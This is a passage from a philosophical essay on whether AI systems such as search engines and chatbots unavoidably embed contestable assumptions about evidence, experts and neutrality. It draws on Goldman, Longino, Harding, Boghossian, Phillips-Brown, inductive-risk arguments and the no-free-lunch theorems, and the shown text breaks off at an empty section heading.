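Wittgenstein's hinges support the claim that AI systems embed assumptions, but only assumptions that nobody is likely to object to. A chatbot that learned from human writing will answer as if the earth is old and other people exist, and its critics assume the same things. People who accuse a chatbot of bias usually object to assumptions they don't share, such as the assumption that a government's statistics are more reliable than a trade union's. Wittgenstein's examples don't show that a system must contain any assumptions of that kind.

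### Choosing between experts

Disputed assumptions are harder to avoid when someone has to rely on experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and knows too little about the subject to judge it directly. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the layperson might use:

- the arguments that the two experts give
- how many other experts agree with each of them
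- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past track records

Experts' arguments are often little help to a layperson, who can't check their technical premises. A layperson can notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered. This is some evidence of greater expertise, but good coaching can produce the same impression. Experts' interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An entire field can also share a bias, which makes its members' agreement weaker evidence for an outsider than it seems.

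Goldman uses probability theory to work out how much agreement is worth. Let H be the disputed claim. The weight of expert X's belief in H is the ratio

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If X would believe H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 4, and a layperson who began at 50% should move to 80%. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the layperson multiplies the first ratio by another:

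P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false).

If Y is as reliable as X and reached the conclusion independently, this ratio is also 4. The combined ratio is then 16, and the layperson should move to about 94%. But if Y simply repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the layperson should stay at 80%. The layperson should also stay at 80% if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to do so when X is right, and adding a thousand such followers would not change this. Goldman therefore denies that a layperson should side with creationists over evolutionary scientists if there were more creationists. He assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

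This is a problem for any system that learns from what is common. *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice* argues that machine learning shows something like "epistemic conformism", a tendency to treat information as relevant because it is statistically dominant. Such a system would count a thousand web pages that repeat one press release as a thousand independent sources. Developers remove duplicate pages from training text, but a filter that catches exact copies can miss paraphrases of the same press release.

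Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence of who is an expert. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anybody there on the day will be able to look up and see. By checking enough predictions like this, a layperson can recognise an expert without becoming one. Experts identified this way can then vouch for colleagues and students. The check doesn't assume any astronomy, so it isn't circular as a check on perception is.

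Anyone who relies on experts, and any system that summarises them, has to give these kinds of evidence some weight. Somebody who relies mainly on credentials will often trust different people from somebody who relies mainly on freedom from financial interests. So nobody can defer to experts without a baseline, but Goldman gives reasons for thinking that some baselines are better than others. For example, it is a mistake to count how many experts agree without considering whether some of them copied their views from others.

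### Situated knowledge and strong objectivity

Feminist philosophers of science add that what people take for granted depends partly on their place in society. In her 1988 essay "Situated Knowledges", Donna Haraway attacked what she called the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere. She argued that all knowledge comes from people in particular places who see part of what is there. She also rejected relativism, because she thought that people who claim to see equally well from everywhere avoid answering for their own viewpoint, as do people who claim to have none.

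Helen Longino argues that evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions that connect the two, and that social assumptions can enter careful research this way. For example, archaeologists could interpret chipped stones from early human sites as tools that men made for hunting or as tools that women made for gathering and preparing plants. The stones fit both accounts, but a researcher who has always assumed that men drove human evolution may choose the first without noticing.

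Longino still thinks objectivity is possible, but as a property of communities that comes in degrees. A scientific community is more objective if it has recognised places to publish criticism, changes its views in response, judges work by shared public standards, and takes qualified people seriously whatever their social standing. Such a community can correct some of its members' blind spots.

Sandra Harding argued in the early 1990s that the usual idea of objectivity is too weak. When researchers repeat one another's experiments, they tend to expose assumptions that vary from one researcher to the next, but repetition will not expose an assumption they all share. Her "strong objectivity" requires researchers to examine their own starting points as critically as their data. She recommended beginning from the lives of people whom a field has ignored, because they are more likely to notice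 what its members take for granted. This is a version of standpoint theory, and it is plausible for some subjects and not others. A wheelchair user probably knows more than most architects about which doors are hard to open, but has no such advantage in estimating the age of the universe.

Kraft (2025), in *On Knowledge in AI*, gives an example of the kind of error that worried Harding. Kraft and colleagues studied 30 of the most popular question-answering and reading-comprehension benchmarks, which developers use to measure how accurately a model reproduces knowledge. All but one were in English, and several of those they analysed for content leaned towards men, Christians and the West. Two laboratories could run the same benchmark, get the same score and agree that a model was accurate, without either noticing how much the questions left out. Kraft criticises AI engineers for treating knowledge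 as if it came from no particular perspective, but the study also shows that people can find and measure this sort of skew. The researchers did so largely by counting, and someone who defended the benchmarks would get the same counts.

### Whether all starting points are equally good

Relativists conclude that because everyone has to start somewhere, no starting point for judging evidence is better than another. The usual example is the dispute between Galileo, who used a telescope to study the heavens, and Cardinal Bellarmine, who treated Scripture as evidence about them. Each could defend his way of judging evidence only by relying on it. The philosopher Paul Boghossian argued against the relativist conclusion in *Fear of Knowledge*. He described it as the view that there are many fundamentally different systems for judging evidence, and no facts that make one "more correct than any of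 the others" (quoted in Kusch, *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*).

The relativist argument, as Bärnthaler (2017) sets it out in a review of the book, depends on imagining an encounter with a coherent and fundamentally different system. Anyone who met one could not justify preferring their own system without circular reasoning. The relativist infers that nobody can have justified beliefs about which system is correct. In *The Paradox Resolved*, Boghossian (2006) replies that people may be unable to know which system is correct in the special case where they have come to doubt their own, but it doesn't follow that they can never know. Boghossian thinks people are entitled to use the system they find themselves with until they have a legitimate reason to doubt it, and that merely being able to imagine an alternative is not such a reason.

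That reply seems to entitle Bellarmine to his system as well. But Boghossian also argues that the two men's systems weren't fundamentally different. Bellarmine trusted his eyes when he read the Bible and when he crossed the street, so he needed some reason to stop trusting them when he looked at the sky. Galileo could therefore argue from something Bellarmine already accepted. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021) object that Boghossian misdescribes the relativist, whose claim is about whether there was any fact about which man's way of proceeding was more rational. But even if there was no such fact in Galileo's time, later evidence could still show which man was right about the sky.

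People can also revise a starting point when it leads them badly astray. Chisholm quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid on a traveller who takes a wrong turning and walks on without suspicion because the road looks fair. When the road ends in a coal pit, it doesn't take great judgment to see that he has gone wrong. Similarly, forecasters who trust a faulty weather station will eventually drop it because it keeps leading them to predict rain on dry days.

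The relativist's inference fails because needing a starting point to judge evidence doesn't make all starting points equal. Still, in some disputes neither side will ever meet a result that forces it to change its view. Nobody will ever directly observe what a king said in private in 1400, and no observation will show how much weight an article on abortion should give each side.

### Whether a machine can presuppose anything

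These arguments concern people, who have beliefs, but a machine can also depend on assumptions in a minimal sense. A bathroom scale gives the right weight only where gravity has its usual strength, so its readings depend on an assumption about gravity even though the scale has no beliefs.

Alston's account of trust in practice is more useful for understanding language models. A person can rely on perception all their life without ever thinking about whether it is reliable. Similarly, a model might answer medical questions as if journals were more credible than forums, even if no engineer wrote that rule and no part of the model states it. The comparison is imperfect because Alston's person has beliefs about goldfinches, while it is disputed whether a model has any beliefs. A lack of beliefs would matter less if Moyal-Sharrock is right that the deepest certainties are ways of acting, but she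 describes these ways of acting as "animal", and a language model is not an animal.

To hold an epistemology in the full sense, a system would presumably have to apply a rule about evidence consistently, recognise it as a rule, and revise it in response to reasons. A chatbot's description of its own rule is poor evidence that it has one, because in Loi's tests one model endorsed opposite rules in different conversations. *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice* acknowledges that treating AI systems as epistemic agents is contentious, and claims only that their workings are analogous to a conformist's attitudes.

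The analogy is enough for questions about bias. Goldman's test of track records, for example, compares answers with results, so it works whether or not a chatbot believes anything. Whether the chatbot has beliefs would matter more to somebody who wanted to blame it or accept its word as testimony, because only something with a point of view can be sincere.

### A thermostat, a chess engine, a proof checker and a chatbot

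The claim that *every* AI system assumes some view of credible sources, experts and languages is easiest to test on simple machines. Not all of the following examples count as AI, but a claim about every system should hold in the simple cases.

A thermostat switches the heating on when its sensor reads below a set temperature. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued in 1979 that people could ascribe beliefs even to thermostats, such as the belief that the room is too cold. If so, a thermostat has very few beliefs. It relies entirely on its sensor, and nothing can count for it as evidence against the sensor's readings. The weak embedding claim therefore holds if a temperature reading counts as evidence, but a thermostat contains no assumptions about experts or languages. The strong claim, that a system contains a contestable theory of knowledge, fails. If someone puts the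 sensor beside a radiator, the room will always be too cold, and an ordinary thermometer will show by how much.

A chess engine searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions. The scores depend on assumptions, such as that a queen is worth about nine pawns, or on patterns that a neural network has learned from millions of games. These assumptions can be systematically wrong. Engines have often misjudged fortresses, where the weaker side can keep the stronger side out indefinitely, because they count the stronger side's extra pieces as an advantage. Programmers have worked out the correct result for practically every position with seven or fewer pieces, so anyone can check an engine's scores against those results. The weak claim holds as a claim about inductive bias, but the strong claim fails again, because a reasonable person has no grounds to defend a scoring rule that keeps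 losing games.

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, regardless of who wrote it. Most mathematics in Lean uses up to three axioms beyond the basic logic. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, another concerns grouping equivalent objects together, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets a mathematician pick an object from any non-empty collection without saying how. Users can ask Lean to list the axioms behind any proof.

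Most mathematicians accept these axioms, but constructive mathematicians object to the third because they think a proof that something exists should show how to find it. So Lean embeds a written, consistent view of what counts as proof, and some reasonable people reject that view. A strong embedding claim therefore holds for Lean, although the view covers only proofs, not experts. The example doesn't support the missing-standard claim, because constructive mathematicians can still agree with everyone else that a theorem follows from the axioms on Lean's list, which is all Lean checks.

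Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many people died when colonial troops attacked a village in 1890. The commanding officer reported 12 deaths, while the villagers' descendants have handed down a figure of more than 200. Fifty websites give the officer's figure, but all of them took it from his report. By Goldman's reasoning, they count as one witness, who had an interest in a low number. The descendants may also depend on a single storyteller, and they may have an interest in a high number. Historians disagree about how far to trust oral tradition, and many of the relevant stories may exist only in a language the chatbot handles badly. The weak claim holds in full here because any answer, even one that gives both figures, in effect takes a position on sources, experts and languages.

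Abiri and Towfigh (2026) go further in *Epistemic Subordination*, arguing that generative AI turns the majority's way of knowing into the default and every other way into a deviation. On their account, initial training makes this irreversible, and later training changes a model's output but not its underlying knowledge. As evidence, they cite Google's Gemini model, which produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers after Google instructed it to produce diverse images. This shows that a crude instruction can fail, but not that all later training must. If post-training led a chatbot to give oral testimony more weight across thousands of varied questions, its default way of judging evidence would have changed in the sense that matters to its users. The bulk of internet text also does not express a single way of knowing, since it includes court records, horoscopes and arguments about both.

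The strong claim holds for the chatbot if it consistently favors written records over oral tradition on other questions too, whatever the other evidence. The claim fails if the chatbot's answer changes from 12 to 200 deaths when the user rephrases the question. Excavating the burial ground might settle the number of deaths to both sides' satisfaction, but not whether the chatbot should call the attack a battle or a massacre.

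## The argument that a system's purpose does not settle its output

Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, argues that no search engine can rank pages by relevance alone, because relevance leaves the order of some pages open. He thinks that most of the algorithms that have power over people's lives likewise can't be guided by their purpose alone. His argument challenges one way a company can reply to accusations of bias, which is to say that its system only serves its purpose. A search engine's purpose is to find relevant pages, so if it ranks them by relevance alone, the company's opinions shouldn't affect the order. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended the company to the US Congress in roughly these terms in 2018.

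### Neutrality defined by an aim

On Phillips-Brown's definition, a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in how it produces its results. A tour guide whose job is to show visitors the local sights isn't neutral if he keeps taking them to shops that pay him a commission. Many photocopiers are designed not to copy banknotes, which also makes them non-neutral, because protecting the currency isn't part of copying. Hardly anyone minds this, which fits Phillips-Brown's view that neutrality in this sense is neither good nor bad in itself.

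He uses "aim" to mean what a kind of system is for, not everything its owner wants from it. Search companies want profits, but the philosopher Jessie Munton points out that making a profit isn't part of a search engine's task.

A system can be neutral in this sense and still favour one side in a dispute. Phillips-Brown acknowledges that an aim can itself advantage some groups, and a program built to find flattering stories about one politician could satisfy his definition. He asks whether an aim is enough to determine what a system should produce.

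### Two pages about hurricanes

Suppose a search engine has to rank two pages for the query "hurricane". A long page covers how hurricanes form, an unremarkable storm called Hortense, and forest fires. A short one covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. The long page is more informative, but Katrina is a more prominent example than Hortense, and tornadoes are more similar to hurricanes than forest fires are. Phillips-Brown counts informativeness, prominence and similarity as separate dimensions of relevance, along with whether a page is about the subject at all, and thinks there are probably more.

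The choice of weights can change which page ranks first. Suppose an engineer scores pages on only two dimensions, each out of 10. The Hortense page gets 8 for informativeness and 2 for prominence, and the Katrina page gets 3 and 9. With equal weights, the Katrina page wins by 6 to 5. If informativeness counts for 60% and prominence for 40%, the Hortense page wins by 5.6 to 5.4. The order changes when the weight on informativeness passes about 58%, and knowing what "relevant" means won't help the engineer decide which side of 58% to choose. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because their effect depends on how she counts dimensions. If she split prominence into fame today and fame in the past, it would get twice the weight of informativeness.

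The argument then runs as follows:

1. If any value besides relevance affects the order of the results, the search engine isn't neutral.
2. Relevance has several dimensions, and no weighting of them is the correct one.
3. So relevance leaves the order of some pages open.
4. The engine has to put those pages in some order.
5. So values other than relevance play a role, and the engine isn't neutral.

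Some philosophers would dispute the move to step 3. Phillips-Brown compares relevance to skill at basketball. If Jack dribbles better than Nashid but shoots worse, there may be no fact about who is more skilled. Philosophers who think such comparisons always have an answer would say that one of the hurricane pages is more relevant. But engineers would still need a way to find out which, and in practice they would probably have to guess.

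### Searchers' purposes and random choice

An obvious objection is that the person searching supplies the missing weights. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied, "that's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton stole at all, but Sutton explained why he stole from banks rather than somewhere else. If each typed the question into a search engine, Sutton would want pages about the takings and risks of robbing banks, and the priest would want pages about Sutton's character and upbringing.

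Phillips-Brown agrees that relevance depends on the searcher's purpose and that some purposes settle the weighting completely. But a child who searches for hurricanes out of curiosity has no particular facts in mind, so her purpose doesn't determine whether Katrina matters more than how storms form. This reply works, but relevance may fully determine the ranking when someone is looking for a pharmacy's phone number. The argument therefore shows that a search engine can't be neutral in every search, but not how many searches are affected.

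Another objection is that the engine could choose a weighting at random, so that nobody's values determine the choice. Phillips-Brown answers with the example of a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. The editors agree to draw lots, but they still have to decide whether to draw from all six names or to toss a coin between the parties and then draw a name from the winning party.

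| Method | Chance of a Democrat | Chance of a Republican | Each Democrat | Each Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw among individuals | 2 in 6 | 4 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| Draw by party first | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 |

Drawing among individuals gives every candidate the same chance but favours the Republicans as a party. If the editors draw by party instead, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat is twice as likely to be chosen as each Republican. No lottery can treat both candidates and parties equally. If every candidate has the same chance p, the Democrats have 2p between them and the Republicans have 4p, and those are equal only if nobody gets an interview. The same choice would arise in designing a search engine to rank six pages, each an interview with one candidate. The editors could also draw by sex or by race, which would give different results.

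Still, a reader who worries only about party politics should be satisfied with the draw by party. Phillips-Brown distinguishes global neutrality, which excludes all outside values, from local neutrality, which excludes outside values of a particular kind. His argument rules out only global neutrality, and people who complain of political bias are usually asking for local neutrality. He adds that local neutrality doesn't answer every complaint. Developers of hiring software might weight the dimensions of a good candidate without considering race and still choose weights that rank one racial group lower. Members of that group could reasonably object if other weights would have worked just as well.

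### Overriding and complementing values

If no search engine is neutral, it may seem pointless to complain that one is biased, which is Antony's puzzle again. Phillips-Brown responds by distinguishing two ways in which outside values can affect a ranking. They override relevance when they lead the engine to put a less relevant page above a more relevant one. They complement relevance when they settle an order that relevance leaves open. (The newest version of the paper says "supplement".)

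A company can avoid overriding its search engine's purpose of ranking pages by relevance. After Google changed its algorithm in June 2006, a British price-comparison site called Foundem fell from the top three results to positions in the 70s, although Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it near the top. The European Union later fined Google €2.42 billion for unfairly favouring its own shopping service over competitors such as Foundem. Google could have complied by ranking the more relevant pages higher, and the complaint makes sense even if many different rankings are consistent with relevance.

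People can reasonably object to which values do the complementing, but not to complementing itself, which is unavoidable. Suppose a company gives popularity a high weight to save on computing costs, and Black-run businesses are on average less popular than white-run ones. The weighting will push Black-run businesses down the search results, even though it never puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one. Their owners can fairly ask why the company's computing costs should decide how equally relevant pages are ranked.

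Overriding isn't always wrong, either. One kind of affirmative action in hiring prefers applicants from disadvantaged groups only when relevant qualifications don't settle who ranks higher. Another kind overrides those qualifications by ranking these applicants above better-qualified people. Somebody could defend the second kind by arguing that justice matters more than hiring the best-qualified person.

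A search engine can also fail at its own aim. In 2000, Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum criticised search engines for relying heavily on the number of links to a page to judge its relevance. Dominant groups' pages tended to attract more links, so the engines overestimated their relevance and underestimated that of minority voices. Phillips-Brown called this "failing-on-its-own-terms bias" in an earlier draft. Safiya Noble found that search engines returned sexualised pages for "Black girls" to people who weren't looking for them. By mid-2024 the major engines had stopped doing this for "Black girls", so the fault was avoidable, but they still did it for "Thai girls".

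Auditors can therefore detect some biases by comparing what a system does with its aim, whether or not the aim favours anyone. This contradicts the claim that bias can't be measured without a neutral standard, at least when outside values override the aim or the system fails to achieve it. When outside values only complement the aim, the aim can't serve as the standard, and a critic has to argue about the values themselves.

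A company that demotes a rival can say that it merely weighted relevance differently, and it can be hard to tell from outside whether that is true. The best evidence against that claim would be a page that ranks above another that is more relevant on every dimension, because no weighting could produce that order.

### Which aim counts

A company might try to escape a charge of bias by choosing a convenient aim. Phillips-Brown imagines a search engine whose operator says it ranks pages by relevance but secretly designs it to serve the "S Party". If the engine hides relevant pages that would embarrass the party, it is biased relative to its stated aim but not its intended one. If its developers take less care to protect women in the party than men, it is also biased relative to the intended aim, and the women could complain about that.

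The law can also supply an aim. In an example from Phillips-Brown's earlier draft, the law requires an agency to distribute vaccines according to the number of infections in each province, but the agency withholds them from provinces that a certain party governs. The agency is biased relative to the legal aim, whatever its officials meant to do. A critic therefore has to say which aim a system departs from. When members of the public complain, the stated aim is usually the natural choice, because people rely on what a company says its product does.

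Changing a system's aim can change what counts as bias. In December 2016, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a page from the neo-Nazi group Stormfront giving ten reasons why it supposedly didn't. A Google spokesperson said that algorithms calculated a page's relevance and that a high ranking wasn't an endorsement. Phillips-Brown accepts that the page was relevant, since a claim and its denial both bear on whether the claim is true. So an engine that aimed only at relevance would have been right to rank it highly, and demoting it because it was false would have been a bias. If the engine also aimed at truth, demoting it would not have been a bias. Google did demote the page. Avoiding a bias is worthwhile only to the extent that the aim is, and few people would want Google to go back to aiming only at relevance.

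Phillips-Brown may concede too much about Stormfront's page. He agrees that relevance depends on the searcher's purpose, and someone who wants to find out what happened has little use for a page full of falsehoods. For that person, truth may already be part of relevance, though a historian of neo-Nazi propaganda would need the page. Even if truth is made an explicit aim, somebody still has to decide how a highly relevant page with one mistake compares with a flawless but less relevant one.

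### Value judgements in science and machine learning

The model for Phillips-Brown's argument comes from the philosophy of science. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgements in their work. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide that its probability is high enough.
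3. That decision presupposes value judgements.
4. So scientists make value judgements as scientists.

Rudner's example for step 3 compares two hypotheses, that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. A mistake about the drug could kill people, so a scientist should demand more certainty about it. In the simplest version of decision theory, a scientist should accept a hypothesis when its probability is above

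cost of accepting it if false / (cost of accepting it if false + cost of rejecting it if true).

If wrongly passing the buckles is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, the threshold is 80%. If wrongly passing the drug is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9%. Laboratory evidence can change the probability, but it can't show how bad a death is compared with a wasted batch.

Philosophers usually present Richard Jeffrey as replying that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that the drug is 98% likely to be safe and let somebody else decide whether that is enough. But according to Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, Jeffrey himself thought this view faced "great difficulties". Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports 98% is accepting the hypothesis that 98% is the right figure. Jeffrey's defenders say that having a degree of confidence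 isn't an act of acceptance. That seems right for an ideal reasoner, but a person who has to publish a number must stop checking it at some point, and when to stop depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that the ideal of value-free science appears to have lost support among philosophers since 2000.

Phillips-Brown takes no side on whether science can be neutral and borrows only the form of the argument. He applies it to software that sorts children in foster care by their risk of abuse if they return home. The aim of sorting them into low, medium and high risk doesn't determine whether high risk begins at 10%, 20% or 50%. Jeffrey's reply would help here, because the software could print the percentage instead of the label, but it wouldn't help with a search engine, which has to put some page at the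 top.

Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, applies Rudner's argument to machine learning. Software that recognises human shapes can be wrong a quarter of the time if it only switches on office lights, but it has to be nearly perfect in a self-driving car. Johnson also answers Jeffrey's reply, which might seem to exempt COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend and leaves the decision to them. She argues that such scores do sway judges, and that most machine-learning programs classify things themselves rather than only giving probabilities. She also regards choosing between conflicting measures of fairness as a value judgement.

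Johnson's other main argument, taken from Longino, is that values enter even when developers appeal only to scientific virtues such as simplicity. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, research showed that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many were unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson argues that the researchers' simple assumption, that men's metabolism could stand for everyone's, reflected men's privileged place in society. The example shows that a preference for simplicity can carry a social bias. It shows less clearly that scientists need social values to correct that bias, because the dose was also wrong by the ordinary scientific standard of accuracy.

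Ravit Dotan argues from theorems about the limits of learning without assumptions. In Sterkenburg's account, Dotan reasons that accuracy can't help anyone choose between hypotheses unless they assume something about the problem, and that other scientific virtues, such as simplicity, would then need a justification that doesn't rely on accuracy. She concludes that moral, political or practical values are natural candidates to supply it. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) make a related claim about the field as a whole, that its major changes of direction are not and cannot be objective.

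Sterkenburg argues that Johnson and Dotan both reach their conclusions too quickly, because people can choose an assumption simply because they think it is true. A chemist who believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form can examine one sample of a salt and predict the form of the rest. Her assumption fills the gap in the evidence, and she makes it in order to be accurate. Sterkenburg agrees that other considerations always enter in practice. In 1989, for example, the designers of a program for reading handwritten digits couldn't train it directly on the number of misread digits, because their method required a smoother measure of error. They chose one for mathematical convenience, a value separate from the aim of reading digits but hardly a political one. So even if every algorithm involves value judgements, it doesn't follow that they all have a political slant.

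### Whether the argument applies to chatbots

Phillips-Brown says the argument also covers search engines that use generative AI to answer a query directly. A general chatbot is a harder case because it has no single task. It might translate a lease, play the villain in a story or explain a tax. Its makers may want it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and people disagree about which of these should come first.

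A system's purpose settles less of its output when it has several aims. Phillips-Brown gives the example of software that assigns each defendant a single score for two risks, committing another crime and failing to appear in court. If one defendant is slightly more likely to reoffend and another slightly more likely to miss court, the two aims don't determine who should score higher. A chatbot's aims conflict in the same way when a truthful answer about drug doses might help someone harm themselves. The claim that a system's purpose doesn't settle its output is therefore at least as strong for chatbots as for search engines.

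The distinction between overriding and complementing is harder to apply, because it requires an aim definite enough to make some answers better than others. Many requests have such an aim. If a user asks for a summary of a report on a medicine, and the chatbot leaves out the main side effect because the manufacturer is an important customer, a commercial interest has overridden the aim. But suppose a user writes only "tell me about immigration", and the answer gives most of its space to economic benefits and little to pressure on housing. Those proportions may be right if the aim is to report what economists study most, but wrong if it is to cover what worries voters. A critic who says the company's politics overrode the aim and a defender who says they only complemented it may be disagreeing about what the aim was.

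People who disagree about a chatbot's purpose can still criticise some of its answers without settling that disagreement. If it overstates the number of immigrants tenfold, it fails whether its aim is to inform, to help or to be fair to both sides. An auditor can count such failures without choosing between the aims, just as they could rank one page below another that is more relevant in every respect.

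For the remaining cases, a company could at least try to justify its choice of aim to people who disagree with one another. *Lecture I* (2024), on how algorithms govern people, distinguishes neutrality of outcome, which it considers unattainable, from neutrality of justification, which means defending decisions on grounds that people can broadly agree on. It argues that algorithms make the second kind harder to achieve because somebody has to design every option. A company could probably get wide agreement that its chatbot should state immigration figures correctly, but not on whether an answer about immigration should begin with wages, housing or refugees.

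## What mathematics shows about learning and fairness without assumptions

A set of examples does not settle how the next case will turn out, just as a search engine's purpose does not settle the order of some pages. Mathematicians can count exactly how many answers the examples leave open. Theorems about learning are the most rigorous support for the embedding claim, and people sometimes treat theorems about fairness as proof of the missing-standard claim. The theorems are correct, but they prove less than people often conclude from them.

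### No free lunch

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that every learning program needs an inductive bias, by which he meant some basis other than fit with the examples for preferring one generalisation to another.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, show why with an example about bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner that has tried five kinds must predict whether each of the other three is tasty. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label those three, and all eight fit the five results equally well. Each untried kind is tasty in four of the eight labellings.

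Whatever the learner predicts, it gets all three kinds right under one labelling, two right under three labellings, one right under another three, and none right under the last. That makes 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 correct predictions out of 24, or 50%. The learner averages 50% whether it extends the pattern it has seen, reverses that pattern, or always predicts "tasty".

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that with n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) labellings fit the data, and each label for an unseen input appears in the same number of them. With two labels, if every labelling is equally likely, every learner has an expected error of exactly 50% on inputs it hasn't seen. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first results of this kind in the 1990s, under names that included "no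 free lunch".

Wolpert points out a consequence for cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). A researcher holds back some of the data, tests each method on it and uses the one that does best. Using the one that does worst would work just as well on average over all possible problems. Wolpert adds that it is hard to imagine any scientist preferring this perverse method.

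Past experience doesn't remove the need for an assumption, because learning which methods tend to work is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures born with a fixed response to each of 19 stimuli, with 19 possible responses to each. The creatures face one stimulus a day, and only those that respond correctly survive. If the first population contains every possible set of responses in equal numbers, then no matter how many days the survivors have lived through, they still have only a 1 in 19 chance of surviving a stimulus they haven't faced before. Real evolution presumably avoided this problem because chemistry produces simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones, so the starting population was never uniform.

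### Grue

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that it is hard to choose between labellings by preferring the simplest. A thing is "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined from 2050 onwards.

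Which hypothesis is simpler depends on the language used to state it. In English, "grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a date. Suppose "bleen" means the reverse: blue if examined before 2050, and otherwise green. Somebody who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen", and would find "green" contrived for the same reason.

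Computer scientists often measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data, but this length depends on the programming language. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes a similar point about modern machine learning, where developers may favour models whose internal numbers are small. What counts as small depends on how they write the model down, so the way they write it is part of the inductive bias.

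Like Wittgenstein's hinges, Goodman's riddle supports the embedding claim only for assumptions that hardly anyone disputes. It doesn't support the missing-standard claim, since the first emerald dug up in 2050 will show which prediction was right.

### Whether the world is a random draw

The usual objection to the no-free-lunch theorems is that nobody should think every labelling is equally likely. If every labelling were equally likely, a learner could infer nothing about new cases from past ones, so all learners would do equally badly.

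Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give evidence that the real world is different. If a long string of 0s and 1s comes from tossing a fair coin, the chance that any program at least 11 digits shorter could reproduce it is less than one in a thousand. Real datasets compress much further because they contain patterns. They also found that GPT-3, an early large language model, strongly favoured number sequences with short descriptions, and that its larger versions did so more. Even untrained networks with random settings somewhat favoured simple sequences. Learners like these can do well on many unrelated problems because their inductive bias suits the world they learn from.

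Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and doesn't claim it describes the world. He argues that we can't work out which learner suits the world just from knowing that it isn't uniform, because for every distribution that favours one learner, another favours its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that treating all distributions alike repeats the original assumption at a higher level, and that Wolpert has to justify it. Their objection seems right. In their own version of the theorem, which involves no averaging, every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well.

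A proof of this kind for sequences of 0s and 1s goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short form of it:

1. Take any program that gives a probability for the next digit.
2. Build a sequence by always choosing a digit to which the program gives a probability of 50% or less.
3. The program never learns this sequence, however long it runs.
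4. A second program can run the first one, work out which digit comes next and predict the whole sequence perfectly.

So for any program that learns, there is some pattern it can't learn but another program could. This proves the weak embedding claim for anything that learns from data, in the sense that the learner's success depends on an assumption that could be false. It doesn't show that the assumption is about experts, sources or languages, since it could just be a preference for short programs.

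An inductive bias can also be flexible. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) describes the inductive biases of large language models as more like soft preferences than hard limits on what they can learn. With soft preferences, enough evidence can lead a model to a conclusion it initially assigned a low probability.

"Every learner has an inductive bias" is a much weaker claim than "every chatbot is unfair to someone". But an inductive bias can still lead to unfairness. Stinson gives the example of Street Bump, an app that used drivers' phones to detect bumps so that a city could allocate road repairs more fairly. Smartphones were more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, so the app found more bumps there. In effect, it assumed that roads without reports were smooth. That assumption disadvantaged poorer people, and an engineer could have measured by how much by inspecting the roads.

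### Weighing sources that disagree

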